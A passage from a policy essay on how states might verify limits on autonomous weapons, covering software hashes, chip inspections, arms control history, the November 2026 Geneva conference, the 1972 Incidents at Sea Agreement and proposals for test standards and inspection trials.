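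This is a clever way to protect secrets, but it has gaps. Inspectors who trace a firing order to a radio link still don't know whether a person or a computer sent it. The two sides would also have to agree on who builds the broadcasting device. If the owner builds it, it could send the old hash while the drone runs new software. If the rival builds it, the owner may suspect that it also reports the drone's position. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so a force that updates its drones every few days would need inspections just as often. An AI agent whose behavior changes through its memory could keep the same hash. Mittelsteadt himself warns that many current systems are too interconnected to divide up this way, and that opening them to inspectors makes them easier to hack.

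He also suggests that inspectors look for AI chips, which are processors designed for AI calculations. If the part of a drone that fires the weapon neither contains nor connects to such a chip, AI probably does not control it. Inspectors could check this without reading any software. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and he concedes that they may be enough for small drones. A drone may also have an AI chip for an innocent purpose, such as navigation.

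Much of the other research on checking AI agreements concerns far larger computers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, for example, examines ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and large training runs. These might help with the big models inside decision-support systems, but they would miss a recognition program trained on a few machines. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, but they leave this hypothesis for others to test.

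Interviews and intelligence can uncover what a state hasn't disclosed. The 2025 United Nations brief *Verification of frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection among four ways to check on AI developers. Insiders matter because they know what the software is for. The world learned of hidden parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Inspectors can't rely on such defections, and an engineer in a dictatorship would need great courage to speak to them. Satellites, which disproved the missile gap, can count drones but can't see their software. In wartime, an army can take apart the drones it shoots down, which may be the best available way to examine a rival's software.

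Several weak methods might work better when combined. Three methods that each had a 30% chance of catching a violation would together have a 66% chance, if they failed independently. Their failures might not be independent, because a government that forges its declarations will probably also coach its engineers before the interviews.

Some of these methods have been used in other fields, but no rival states are publicly known to have used them to check an autonomous weapon.

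| Method | What people have already done | What is missing for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The United States and Russia exchanged lists of nuclear missiles | An agreed definition of what to count |
| Observed tests | The two countries exchanged recordings from missile test flights | A test that reassures a rival without exposing weaknesses |
| Sealed logs | Companies keep digital records that reveal tampering | Proof that a log is complete and its entries are true |
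| Proof of software | Hashes protect Bitcoin and ordinary software | A device that both sides trust inside a weapon |
| Chip inspection | Inspectors used neutron detectors on missiles | A way to rule out AI on ordinary processors |
| Interviews and intelligence | A defector exposed parts of Iraq's programmes | Safe access to the engineers |

Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the monitoring devices that researchers propose for AI chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which describes itself as cautiously optimistic, says some things can be checked today but doubts that tools made for industry will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. The proposals suggest where engineers might start, but they are not yet ready to be written into a treaty.

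### The decline of inspected agreements

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight each had. Nearly 40% had none. States made 17 agreements with independent inspection in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

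The study came out of a two-day research event, and its categories are open to argument. For instance, it counts the first big US–Soviet agreement on nuclear missiles, signed in 1972, as inspected, while Coe and Vaynman use it as an example of an agreement that each side monitored from outside. Counting only new agreements can also exaggerate the decline, because old ones may stay in force. Inspectors still work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example. But a few disputed cases can't explain a drop from 17 to none.

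Wan and colleagues conclude that inspection requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that trust matters less than what inspectors would see. Both accounts are discouraging about inspecting autonomous weapons at present, because the major powers distrust each other and keep the weapons' software secret.

Biological weapons may be the closest precedent. States banned them in 1972 but have never agreed on a formal inspection system. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons: many governments and companies are involved, laboratories all over the world can do the research, and most of it also has peaceful uses. All three reasons apply to military AI, which Fujimoto and Benz expect to be even harder to check.

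Some sceptics think the main problem is enforcement rather than detection. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington often avoids confronting violators because it wants to keep the agreement and the talks alive. If so, a better detector would achieve little. The 31% threshold in the invented example applies only if a state caught cheating always loses the 40 points. If the other side punished only half the violations it discovered, a cheating state would lose an average of 20 points even if detection were certain, slightly more than the 18 it could gain.

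### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have mainly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A five-day conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states in favour. The United States instead proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). A campaigner quoted in the same report said Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left the legal status open.

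The United States, Russia and Israel argued that the existing law of war is sufficient. Russia had also argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with defence interests. Turkey told other delegations that references to human control should not create new legal standards or require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. In practice, a badly worded rule might ban a ship's automatic guns, which may have to fire before anyone could approve each shot.

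The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that existing law does not adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict or control. Human Rights Watch warns in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

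The law of war already applies to these weapons, as the objectors say, but it sets no failure rate for testers to aim for. Türk's second ban would come closer to a rule about assurance, because a state would have to find out how its weapon behaves in order to comply. But a government could still claim to understand its weapon well enough, and others would have trouble proving it wrong.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed through the last night of talks. Lex International, which published his account, campaigns for binding rules. By Friday afternoon the delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which few seemed to understand. Supporters then dropped the word "protocol" and proposed an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus,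 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were gone from the text by half past three.

On November 21, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". An expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding, according to the legal news site Jurist.

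The group's previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Moving from elements to an instrument is modest progress. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) saw it as two more years of delay. Both descriptions are fair, since the experts now have a document to write but any member can still stop them from finishing it.

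The number of supporters depends on what is being asked. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement, more than the convention's total membership. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating one.

These supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. In 2007, states frustrated by the same consensus rule began separate talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They allowed voting and set a two-year deadline, and 111 states signed the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since. Wan and colleagues nevertheless think the treaty has damaged the reputation of states that use cluster munitions. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could shape what most countries buy, but it would leave out the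 rivals most likely to race.

### Voluntary declarations

Voluntary declarations from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have also lost support, as Hiebert describes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. China endorsed the first declaration in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries signed, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused.

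Whether a state signs a declaration is weak evidence of what it does, and the declarations provide no inspectors to check. The United States signed in Seoul and cut its operational test office eight months later. A government that refuses to sign may still test its weapons well but dislike making promises to other states.

### The agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided, and their aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. In May 1972 the two governments agreed on rules to prevent such incidents. The rules required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals, and banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met each year to go through complaints.

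Serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies became less common after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, although it limited no weapons, provided for no inspections and set no minimum distance between ships. The two navies also kept talking when relations worsened in the 1980s. The general improvement in relations in 1972 may also have helped. The rules couldn't stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

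These rules needed no inspectors because the crew on the receiving end could see a violation. States could write similar rules for autonomous boats and aircraft. A treaty might forbid an uncrewed boat from coming within 500 metres of another country's warship in peacetime. The warship's radar would show whether the boat had obeyed, regardless of whether a person or a program had steered it. The boat's owner would also have a reason to test its steering, since the rival would notice every failure.

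Such rules are most useful for preventing an accident that would start a war. They would help less with choosing targets during a war, when the people who see the mistake may be dead and the enemy will not believe the owner's explanation. Fujimoto and Benz cite a warning that other governments may mistake an AI accident for an attack, and that the owner may be unable to explain what went wrong or promise that it won't happen again. A yearly meeting of officers would be a poor place to settle an urgent crisis, but the officers would know whom to call when one happened.

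### Test standards and accident reports

Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think these measures may currently suit military AI better than treaty limits. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) likewise recommend that competitors begin a regular dialogue now about how they might use AI in war, though they also think states could ban some uses if the ban were clear and verifiable.

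Rivals could agree on how to test without exchanging results. They might share a definition of wrongful engagement and require 300 clean trials in each of ten conditions, including jamming and loss of the radio link. Neither side could confirm that the other had run all 3,000 trials, but each side's testers could point to an international standard when a programme manager wanted to stop at 500. The standard would do little to restrain a state that gains by cutting its tests.

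Exchanging accident reports requires more openness, though a state could choose which faults to report. Knowing that a certain battery catches fire in hot weather would be of almost no use to an enemy, but knowing that a drone mistakes a cheap decoy for a tank would be very useful, at least until engineers fixed the fault. States could begin by reporting faults that enemies can't easily exploit and add others after repairing them. Reports would also need to include the number of flights, which a state might regard as secret.

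A government could hide its worst accidents and still receive the other side's reports. The danger is limited as long as nobody treats the reports as proof of safety. An engineer who learns that a rival's drones kept flying after losing their radio link can check her own drones for the same fault, even if the rival has hidden other accidents.

### Trials that include cheating

Diplomatic texts are poor evidence of what governments would accept in private or do in practice. The Geneva text, settled at half past three in the morning, goes only as far as every member would tolerate at that point. Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations, so its objection may reveal little about which rules Russia would accept. Delegates also did much of the bargaining in private, so outsiders must rely on accounts from people who wanted a particular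 result.

Feasibility studies describe how a method should work if the engineering succeeds and both sides cooperate, but a treaty needs methods that work even when a state is trying to cheat. Mittelsteadt acknowledges this, calling his report a list of "possibilities, not answers".

Friendly countries could test inspections without waiting for a treaty. One team would receive 40 drones and secretly change the software on 20 of them. A second team, from another country, would inspect all 40 under agreed limits and say which ones had been changed. A third would study the inspectors' notes and try to work out how to defeat the drones. The exercise would produce a detection rate and some idea of what the inspections revealed. Coe and Vaynman's argument depends on both quantities, and nobody has yet measured either for an autonomous weapon.
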